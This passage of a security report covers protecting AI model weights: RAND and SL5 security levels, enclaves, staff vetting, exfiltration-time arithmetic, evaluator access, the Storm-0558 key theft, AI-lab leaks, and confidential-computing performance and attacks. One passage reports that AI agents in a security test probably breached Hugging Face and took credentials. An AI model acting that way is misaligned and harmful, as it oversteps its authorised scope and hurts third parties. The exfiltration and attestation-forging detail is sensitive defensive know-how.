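RAND offered the levels as a calibration tool and explicitly not as a standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors. It calls the original scale weight security levels and adds a parallel scale of insight security levels. A developer could aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, so a record marked only "SL4" is now ambiguous.

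The other extension, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), turns the top level into requirements. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though being acknowledged doesn't imply endorsement. The draft is an overlay on NIST's general security catalogue and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it significantly, so any record that cites it needs the version number.

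The threat analysis considers an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and the network it describes has no connection to the internet. Tern could not run on that network because it serves customers. Suppose that Quillmere trains a second model of the same size, Heron, and uses it only for internal research.

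| Requirement | Field in the record | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | Storage areas | Enclave N1, one building; encrypted drives during approved transfers |
| Permit-by-exception code | Access rights | E only for signed programs on list 14; no interactive sessions |
| Dual authorization | Access rights | C2, R2, Z2; one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian |
| Sensitivity levels | Custodian | Head of model security, SenL-5; screened January 11, 2027, next due February 11, 2028 |
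| Key protection | Related assets | Key-encryption key H-3 in an HSM; accelerator keys in the chips, out of the host's reach |
| Limit on outbound bandwidth | Input and output | 12 kbit/s for all connections together, set in hardware; calculated for 1 TB |

A *weight enclave* is an isolated part of the internal network, within a single building, that contains the weights and the few systems that need them directly. Companies may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Data too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Each drive then counts as a storage area, and its entry should give the serial number, the hash of the contents, the two people who carried it and the date of erasure. The decryption key should go by a different route.

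Software inside an enclave is subject to a *permit by exception* rule, so nothing runs unless the company has tested, approved and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding there. Access rights therefore apply to a particular version of a program as well as to a person, and the record needs the number of the approved list. Signing alone isn't enough, because an intruder might leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless on their own. The draft calls for safeguards against this but lists their feasibility as an open question.

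Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments that allow unreviewed code. Quillmere's research agent would work there and query Heron through an interface, much as it already queries checkpoints.

### Who may approve, and who may enter

The company designates which commands require dual authorization, with an emphasis on weights and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two approvers for an operation on weights must be a custodian at the highest of five *sensitivity levels* (SenL-1 to SenL-5). The company can enforce dual authorization with an approval system or with split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret. The log should contain both approvers' names, their levels on that day and the exact operation they approved.

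Requiring two approvers protects against bribery only if the same person can't win over both. According to RAND, recruiters needn't admit whom they work for and can invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs. Two close colleagues with the same grievance might accept the same story. In its control, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and Quillmere could also choose approvers from different departments.

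The sensitivity levels grade every job by its access. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one for US government clearances.

| Level | Obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement and periodic checks; SenL-1 is ordinary company access, with rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; interviews with the person and with references |
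| SenL-5 | Custodians of weights: special protocols, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving, rescreening every 13 months |

RAND suggests extensive screening every six months, starting at SL3, for people with access to weights. The newer draft relies more on continuous monitoring between screenings. Neither interval is based on evidence that it catches more spies than the other, so a company should record which interval it chose and why.

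The draft's rule on entry may be harder to follow than the rule on approvals. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Staffing one enclave around the clock would take Quillmere 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people at 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. This would still fit within RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy weights.

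But the protected areas also include every office with access to the internal network. Read literally, the rule means that an ordinary researcher at SenL-3 or SenL-4 needs a SenL-5 escort to sit at a terminal. The company would have to give hundreds of researchers a level meant for custodians, or hire many escorts. A later version could fix this with separate rules for offices and enclaves.

### What the draft says about keys

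Each accelerator in an enclave must have an identity key installed at the factory and its own key store that the host computer can't read. It must also be able to block the host from reading its memory, which would close the gap in Quillmere's matrix where an administrator could read weights in use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips don't meet these requirements. (A later section covers tests of such hardware.) Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

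These rules concern where keys are stored and which devices use them. The draft sets no cryptoperiods and no procedure for destroying a key, so Quillmere still needs NIST's guideline for those fields. The draft also has no rules for API signing keys, since the isolated network has no customers.

At SL5, RAND also prohibits any recovery system for keys that protect weights, so if the staff lose the key, the company loses the data. This rules out a help desk that can restore access, though a planned second copy in another HSM seems compatible with the rule. The record for key H-3 should give the number of copies and state that there is no other way to recover the key, so that anyone deleting an old HSM knows the data will be lost if no copy remains.

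### How long an export takes

A limit on outbound bandwidth is meant to work even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. The time it buys is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A byte has 8 bits, so 1 TB is 8 × 10¹² bits:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s

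This assumes that the thief takes the whole file at full precision over one connection, using all of its capacity without a break. Sharing the connection with legitimate traffic would slow the theft. Most of the other assumptions make the company look safer than it is.

Compression is the first problem. RAND advises companies to assume 4 bits per weight when calculating size, even if they store 16, because 4-bit versions still perform decently. At 4 bits, Heron shrinks to 250 GB. A thief may need only part of that. Many models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given word, and RAND considers it possible that a quarter of the weights would provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit version is 62.5 GB, one sixteenth of the original file.

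| What the thief takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 12 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits (1 TB) | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 21 years |
| All weights at 4 bits (250 GB) | 33 minutes | 23 days | 5.3 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits (62.5 GB) | 8 minutes | 5.8 days | 16 months |

RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less. The last row shows why a tenth may be too high an estimate. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the full file would take 93 days to transfer, but the security team might have less than a week.

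The 12 kbit/s limit in Heron's record comes from RAND's example for SL4, which caps yearly output at 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model this is 50 GB a year, or about 12.7 kbit/s, which Quillmere rounds down. RAND notes that the right percentage needs more research, and Thiergart and colleagues give no number. The record should therefore include the calculation, so that somebody can repeat it when the model changes. RAND's other ceiling, for SL5, is a fixed 50 GB a month, which is a weakness because a full 4-bit copy of Heron could get out in five months, and a smaller model sooner. The SL4 percentage cap would still apply to the network connections, however.

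The limit also has to apply to the total across all routes. If two enclaves have separate limits, a thief can take half of the model from each in half the time. Data carried out on drives bypasses the network limit. Carrying a full 1 TB drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 Gbit/s, not counting the time it took to fill the drive. RAND therefore wants any storage device that leaves the isolated network to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, with an exception for HSM-like devices. The draft standard permits whole models to travel on encrypted drives, so under that standard the approval and logging of drives matter at least as much as the network limit.

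The method doesn't work for a public service. If one of Tern's server groups writes 5,000 tokens of text a second (an invented figure) at about four bytes each, it sends out 630 GB a year. Under RAND's 5 percent limit, it could send only 50 GB. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to be much larger than the output the company needs from it. Quillmere can't meet this condition for Tern, so it has to rely on an interface that returns only text and on monitoring for unusual traffic.

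### Rules for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need access that these limits are designed to prevent. Under RAND's SL4 policy, third parties never get access to weights. But some safety tests require looking inside the model, and evaluators often test checkpoints before release, when the safety training may be unfinished.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates six types of access against seven risks. The types range from sending queries to seeing model internals, training data or computing infrastructure. The risks include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The ratings are again expert judgments. The report was written for RUSI, a British defense and security institute, with support from Google, and draws on 39 experts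 and three workshops.

The authors also use the common division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Quillmere's own rules might look like this:

| Access | What the evaluator sees | Quillmere's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | A named account with a limit on queries; it expires when the contract ends |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the raw scores behind each predicted word | The evaluator submits code, Quillmere runs it, and two people review the results before release |
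| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and development documents | Work in an isolated room with an escort and no devices; only a reviewed report leaves |

White-box access is too broad for a single permission. An evaluator looking for poisoned training data needs the data but perhaps not the weights, so each type of access should be listed and approved separately. Every entry should have an end date, the model version and the name of the employee who closes the account. Hurel and colleagues also assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is worth copying because a developer can delete an account but can't erase results from the evaluator's laptop. Their framework excludes government regulators, so Quillmere needs a separate rule for a visit from the AI Office, because it can't make the office wait for a contract.

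If Quillmere adopted SL4 in full, the access listed in the white-box row would break RAND's rule on third parties. The grey-box arrangement is close to a compromise, since it lets the evaluator's code use the weights without giving the evaluator access to them. It is slower, and the evaluator has to trust that Quillmere ran the code on the right model. If Quillmere gave the evaluator a hash of the checkpoint before testing, the evaluator could at least check later which version the company claimed to have tested.

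### Security against research speed

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some thought rate limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be useless and do severe harm.

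Experts disagreed more deeply about the top levels. A few believed that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, SL5 is a waste of money. The case for it depends on strong defenses working against the best attackers where ordinary ones fail.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that the value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from research inside the company. This makes the models a prime target for states, but it also means companies lose less by isolating them from customers. Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so a company that waits for proof of the danger will be too late. To keep research fast, they allow quick experiments outside the enclaves. They admit that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under their rules, and that private vetting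 may be inadequate without government help.

People who worry that security will slow research can point to several restrictions. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, and so doesn't meet even SL3. At SL4, changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, and the security team can veto product decisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a sharper conflict between security and speed when protecting techniques and know-how, because the top levels would restrict researchers' travel and conversations.

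Heron's limit of 12 kbit/s allows 1,500 bytes a second, or about 375 tokens. If an AI research agent writes 50 tokens a second, only seven agents can send their full output from the enclave at once. If nine-tenths of that output is intermediate reasoning that can stay inside, 75 agents can send the rest. The draft recommends trimming output this way, but researchers who study the reasoning would then have to do so within the enclave, using approved programs.

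Quillmere can restrict who makes copies, name the interface for each role and give every account an end date before this dispute is settled, because these measures cause researchers little inconvenience. For the bandwidth limit, it could spend a month counting how much data each person takes out, without blocking anyone. If 95 of 100 researchers stay below 1 GB, the limit is workable and the other five need a reviewed service. If half of them exceed it, the company has to change how they work first, or they will ask for so many exceptions that the limit has no effect. The trial would measure only how much the limit would disrupt work. To estimate how many thefts it would prevent, Quillmere would still have to rely on judgments like the ones RAND collected.

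## What leaks and key thefts show about missing records

Real thefts are better evidence than experts' judgments, but few are public, and most of the companies involved have published little. In the best documented case, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and traces to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of senior US officials in May and June 2023. The main source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government and industry members, interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

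### A key two years past its retirement date

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key replacement for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and rarely. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing them. No system warned staff about the age of keys still in use. The 2016 key was therefore still valid in June 2023, 27 months after its planned retirement and more than twice the maximum age NIST's guideline suggests.

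A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But in September 2018 Microsoft had begun publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts together, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Any program using the shared list then had to check which kind of account each key was for. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the mail system lacked this check. The company had documented the check but hadn't built it into the code library that other teams used to verify signatures. When the mail team switched to the shared list in 2022, it assumed that the library checked everything and added no check of its own.

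In step 5 of the API request described earlier, the mail system verified the signature but didn't check the issuer. With the stolen key, the intruders could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. The key could have worked on other Microsoft applications too, though Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for mail.

The group was selective about its targets. Microsoft counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

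### Who noticed

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for a mailbox-access log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on June 16 could have been mistaken for normal use, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

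Microsoft at first assumed that somebody had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On June 26 it discovered that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and that its own identity system hadn't issued them. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, before that discovery, so even this account leaves the order of events unclear. Microsoft also had to clear cached data in other systems before the forged tokens stopped working everywhere. Invalidating the key helped investigators because Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so any new token bearing its signature had to come from the intruders.

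Most victims couldn't investigate the earlier weeks of the intrusion. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for customers with cheaper licenses, but it had not collected those logs before then. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but later logs showed access as early as June 6. The campaign may have started before the published date of May 15, because the standard logs covered only 30 days.

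### How the key got out

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation and that the attacker had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published an explanation involving a crash dump, a saved copy of a system's memory, and it revised that explanation six months later. Quillmere turns off crash dumps on its inference servers.

| Question | September 2023 | March 2024 |
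|---|---|---|
| Did a crash dump contain the key? | Yes, after a signing system crashed in April 2021 | Microsoft has found no such dump |
| What did a timing fault in the software do? | It let the key into the dump | It affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key was in it |
| Why did the dump go to the corporate network? | This was standard debugging practice | The rules didn't forbid it, so it could have happened |
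| How did the intruders reach the key? | Most probably through an engineer's account | The same, as a "leading hypothesis" |

Soon after publishing the first version of its post, Microsoft realized that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board in November 2023 but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed because the post had led customers to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. If a company doesn't know how it lost one key, it can't rule out having lost others the same way.

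The engineer's account is a credible but unproven lead. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to the corporate network. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already broken into the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the group used the account to get into Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group found the key there, and it no longer had the relevant logs because of its log retention policies.

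The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. Under that rule, Microsoft's investigators would have had a log going back to 2016. Quillmere, which plans to withdraw key 07 in March 2027, would have to keep that key's logs until at least March 2029.

### Which fields the failures correspond to

| Failure | Field in the lifecycle record | Entry that was needed |
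|---|---|---|
| The key stayed in use after March 2021 | Destruction; key state | A due date, and a warning once it passed |
| Replacement stopped indefinitely | Exceptions | The reason, the approver and a date for restarting |
| Nobody received a warning about old keys | Review date | A fixed date for the custodian to check the key |
| Business mail accepted a consumer key | Related assets, in part | Every list that contained the public key |
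| Crash dumps could leave the signing environment | Storage areas; input and output | A ban on dumps, or the places they may go |
| No log showed how the key got out | Input and output | Permitted routes, and how long to keep the logs for each |

The fourth failure shows that the template needs a field for the services that should accept a key's signatures. Quillmere adds one called "accepted by". For key 07, the entry is "customer API only", with the date of a test in which staff sent a token signed with that key to the employee login system and the system rejected it. Microsoft's engineers intended consumer keys to open only consumer mail, so Quillmere's entry needs a test result as well as a statement of what its engineers intended.

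Microsoft had put some of this in writing, including a retirement date and the check that the mail team left out, but people had to remember to act on it and didn't. The useful entries are therefore the ones that software can enforce. Quillmere can put an end date beside each public key on its signed list, so that API servers automatically stop accepting the key on that day. A late replacement would then cause an outage, which is what made Microsoft stop replacing keys. An alert two weeks before the end date would reduce that risk.

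In Microsoft's original account, the crash happened in April 2021, one month after the key was due to be retired. If Microsoft had destroyed the private key on schedule, that crash couldn't have exposed it. If the private key had leaked earlier in some other way, removing the public key from the list of trusted keys would still have made the private key useless by 2023.

### What Microsoft has changed

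In the first weeks after the discovery, Microsoft replaced its other signing keys and fixed the flaw in how its applications checked tokens. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), by September 2024 the company had moved the keys for consumer and business tokens into hardware security modules and into isolated parts of Windows, with automatic rotation. It then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which shield data from the rest of the host computer.

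By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens to the same kind of protection. It was also using a single standard library to check more than 94 percent of its business tokens, which addresses the mail team's mistake. The company had limited the scope of its sensitive keys and adopted a two-year minimum for keeping security logs, although only six of seven major log categories met the retention standard. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the program's objectives have reached their target and three more are nearly complete, but its summary doesn't name them or give a figure for signing keys.

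Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they don't show whether the remaining 5 percent of machines hold the most important keys. Microsoft also described the changes as protection against the methods it "suspects" the intruders used. The changes are sensible whatever happened in 2021, but nobody can confirm that they would stop a key from getting out the same way again.

The Board recommended several further measures, each already in use at one or more major cloud providers. One is to replace keys frequently, for example every month. If a theft is equally likely on any day, as assumed earlier, monthly replacement would cut a thief's average time with a working key from 60 days, under Quillmere's 120-day limit, to about 15. Another is to look up every token in a database of issued tokens, which Quillmere had planned to do only in emergencies. Google rebuilt its identity system to rely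 on this method as far as possible after hackers broke into the company in 2009. If Microsoft's mail system had used such a database, it would have rejected the forged tokens even though their signatures were valid. The method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system, so they still depend on signatures.

### Four cases at AI companies

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate, and the company has not publicly identified the source. A list of recipients would have identified suspects, but not which of them leaked the weights if they all had identical files. To tell copies apart, a developer can change a few weights slightly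 in each one and record who received which version. The changes have to survive quantization, which a thief may use to shrink the file before sharing it.

A derived copy of a model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it as "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a quantized and watermarked version of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Quillmere's records would list a copy like this as an output with a named recipient and an end date. If Mistral had required the customer to delete the old model when a newer one was ready, the employee might have had nothing to upload, although Mistral would have had to take the customer's word that the model was deleted.

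In 2025, an xAI employee left an API key in a public GitHub repository. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned or private models. It was an ordinary API key, not a signing key, but its account evidently had very broad permissions. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, sent its March 2 alert only to the employee, and the key still worked on April 30, 59 days later. An automatic expiry date, or an alert that also reached the key's custodian, could have ended the exposure much sooner.

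Members of a private online group began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. As far as is known, the group gained only access to the model. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone copied the weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked".

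In a statement quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. The trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had lost its access. The relevant fields are access rights and exceptions. A matrix with one row per company would not show which people had access, and thousands may have worked at those 40 companies and their contractors. Each person needs an entry with an end date, and the system must check that entry at every request, because the group already had a good idea of where to look.

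### Two later incidents that were not thefts of weights

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights or of an API signing key in 2026. Two incidents that year could be mistaken for such a theft. In one, intruders broke into Hugging Face in July and took service credentials, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. They also compromised internal datasets, but the company found no evidence that they had altered the public models it hosts. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents, running in a security test, had probably carried out the attack.

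Hugging Face's records were much better than Microsoft's. Its own monitoring detected the intrusion, and investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. When they tried to analyze the log with a commercial AI model, its safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A developer that plans to use AI for this work should test it beforehand on a sample log.

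The other incident concerns distillation, which doesn't require stolen weights. In September, Anthropic accused seven China-based AI labs of using fake accounts and proxy networks to distill Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### What better documentation could have changed

| Case | Might have prevented | Might have shortened or explained | Could not have affected |
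|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Use of the key in 2023, if software had enforced its end date | The weeks before discovery; the search for how the key got out | The break-in at Affirmed Networks before the purchase |
| Meta | Little, if an approved researcher shared the files | The search for the source, if each copy had a mark | The spread of copies after the first upload |
| Mistral | The leak, if the customer had deleted the old copy in time | The search for the customer responsible | An employee's decision to share a file they could read |
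| xAI | Most of the 59 days, if the key had expired automatically | The delay between the warning and the response | The original mistake of publishing the key |
| Anthropic | Access through the contractor, if every request required a current personal authorization | The time until discovery; the list of accounts involved | An authorized person's willingness to help outsiders |

The entries for prevention all depend on something besides a document, such as an expiry date that software enforces or a customer who actually deletes a file. The evidence supports the Board's conclusion that Microsoft could have avoided the intrusion, but the controls the Board lists are mostly technical. The third column shows most clearly what documentation contributes. Without the relevant logs, Microsoft still had no answer after nine months, even with a team for each of 46 hypotheses.

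A developer that can't work out how its weights were stolen has to assume that its next model is exposed too, and may have to rebuild systems that were never at fault. Explaining a theft is therefore useful even though it does little about the copy already stolen.

### How far five cases can be trusted

In all five cases, the published accounts suggest that someone outside the company reported the problem or made the loss public. The State Department had paid for extra logs, GitGuardian scans public code, and Bloomberg heard from a source. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone published the files. A spy who steals weights has reason to keep quiet, so the public cases probably overrepresent enthusiasts and careless employees. They can't show what share of thefts comes from insiders.

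The amount of detail available about each incident also depends on who investigated it. Microsoft corrected its account because a government panel kept questioning it. No comparable panel has published a review of the four AI cases, so their details come from brief company statements and news reports. A mistake like the one about the crash dump could easily have gone unnoticed in them.

Nor does the absence of a confirmed theft by spies prove much. Suppose that one theft of weights in ten becomes public, and that each is equally likely to do so independently of the others. The chance that ten thefts would all stay hidden is

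0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. With three thefts it is 73 percent. The figure of one in ten is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a better one. There is also no comparison group of similar companies with good and bad records, so the cases can't show how much documentation lowers the risk of theft. Reports under the EU's five-day rule should eventually give the AI Office a less selective set of cases, but companies can report only the thefts they notice.

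## Tests of encryption, confidential computing and model signing

After the theft of its signing key, Microsoft moved its signing services to confidential virtual machines. Quillmere could run Tern the same way. Quillmere's access matrix still lists server administrators as able to read the weights in accelerator memory. Before changing that entry, the head of model security needs to know how the protection works, how much it slows the model down and whether anyone has broken it.

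### From encrypted file to running model

On current NVIDIA servers, confidential computing involves both the CPU and the GPUs. The CPU runs the inference software in a confidential virtual machine (VM) and encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the server's operator never has. Intel's version of this CPU feature is called TDX. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and exchange only encrypted data with the CPU and with each other.

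The weights reach the GPUs in five steps. The hardware details come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The key service is a common design, not a particular product.

1. The server starts the VM and the GPUs in confidential mode. The VM fetches the encrypted weights but can't read them yet.
2. The key service sends the VM a new random number. The CPU and GPUs answer with hardware attestations, which are signed statements of their identity and of the software they loaded. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
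3. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, and that the software is on Quillmere's approved list.
4. If everything matches, an HSM uses key-encryption key W-21 to decrypt the key for the weights. The service encrypts that key so that only this VM can read it, and sends it.
5. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

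If an administrator altered the inference program so that it saved the weights to a drive, the attestation in step 2 would change and the key service would not release the key. The service's log is also good audit evidence because it records which machine received the key, when, and what software that machine was running.

Parts of this design are already in use. KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models, can now decrypt models inside protected hardware, according to Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* describes how dstack, a toolkit for confidential VMs, uses a program inside the VM to answer attestation requests and derive keys.

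### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic but slows communication, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the chips exchange data. Asad and Grunseid ran models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a single H100, an older GPU, in Google's cloud.

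| Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200s | The same | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
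| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues give their two losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent of the slower speed. The table gives losses as percentages of the normal speed, as a capacity planner would. Users also waited 22 and 28 percent longer for the first word of an answer.

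The large difference between the two single-B200 results comes mostly from software. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In one test with standard software, the CPU sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured slowdown was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally takes 4.51. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Other changes let the GPU keep working while it sends finished text back to the CPU. Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the H100 lost time, so it isn't clear how much software improvements would help there.

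Quillmere would need more copies of Tern to make up for lost speed. To serve the same customers, it would need about 62 server groups (60 ÷ 0.97) with a 3 percent loss and 93 with a 35 percent loss. At two copies per group, plus the original and the backup, the maximum in the record would rise from 122 copies to 126 or 188, respectively.

Confidential mode slows training more than inference. Eight B200s took 13 percent longer per step on a 41-billion-weight model and 11 percent longer on one with about 43 billion weights and a different design. Frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. They note that confidential mode blocks the usual direct connection between GPUs in different machines, so data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. The same problem would affect Tern if each of its server groups consists of two machines.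 Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so a test by someone without a stake in the result would be useful.

Loading a model is also much slower with confidential computing, at 3.5 GB a second per GPU instead of 51.6 in one measurement. If 16 GPUs each loaded a sixteenth of Tern at the same time, loading would take 18 seconds instead of about one. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it is a serious problem for services that keep switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested repeated model switching on an H100 and found throughput 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential computing.

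### Attacks with physical access

These benchmarks measure the overhead of the protection, not whether it works. Researchers tested that in 2025 with three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for this kind of protected hardware.) All three require someone to fit a device between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

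Current server chips encrypt the memory contents, but they always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker can therefore learn from repetitions without breaking the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and explains that fixing it requires changing the chip.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to current Intel and AMD servers, using secondhand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They obtained the following:

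- the attestation key of an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date;
- forged attestations, signed with that key, for software running without any protection;
- a passed NVIDIA attestation for an unprotected GPU workload, using a report from a different computer;
- signing keys from inside a confidential VM on an AMD server.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged attestation received Intel's highest rating even though it contained nonsensical software measurements. The GPU result follows from NVIDIA's design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, depends on the CPU's protection.

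Intel replied that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid's test server uses. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD processors.

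A guarded data center makes it much harder to install such a device, but it protects only the machines inside. An attacker who has Tern's encrypted weights file and can connect to Quillmere's key service could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and send the service a forged attestation. If the service accepts attestations from any genuine Intel chip, it will send back the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest a list of individual CPUs in known, secure locations. Flashbots, a company that runs services on TDX, instead designed its protocol so that the data center's operator confirms the machine's location alongside the chip maker's attestation.

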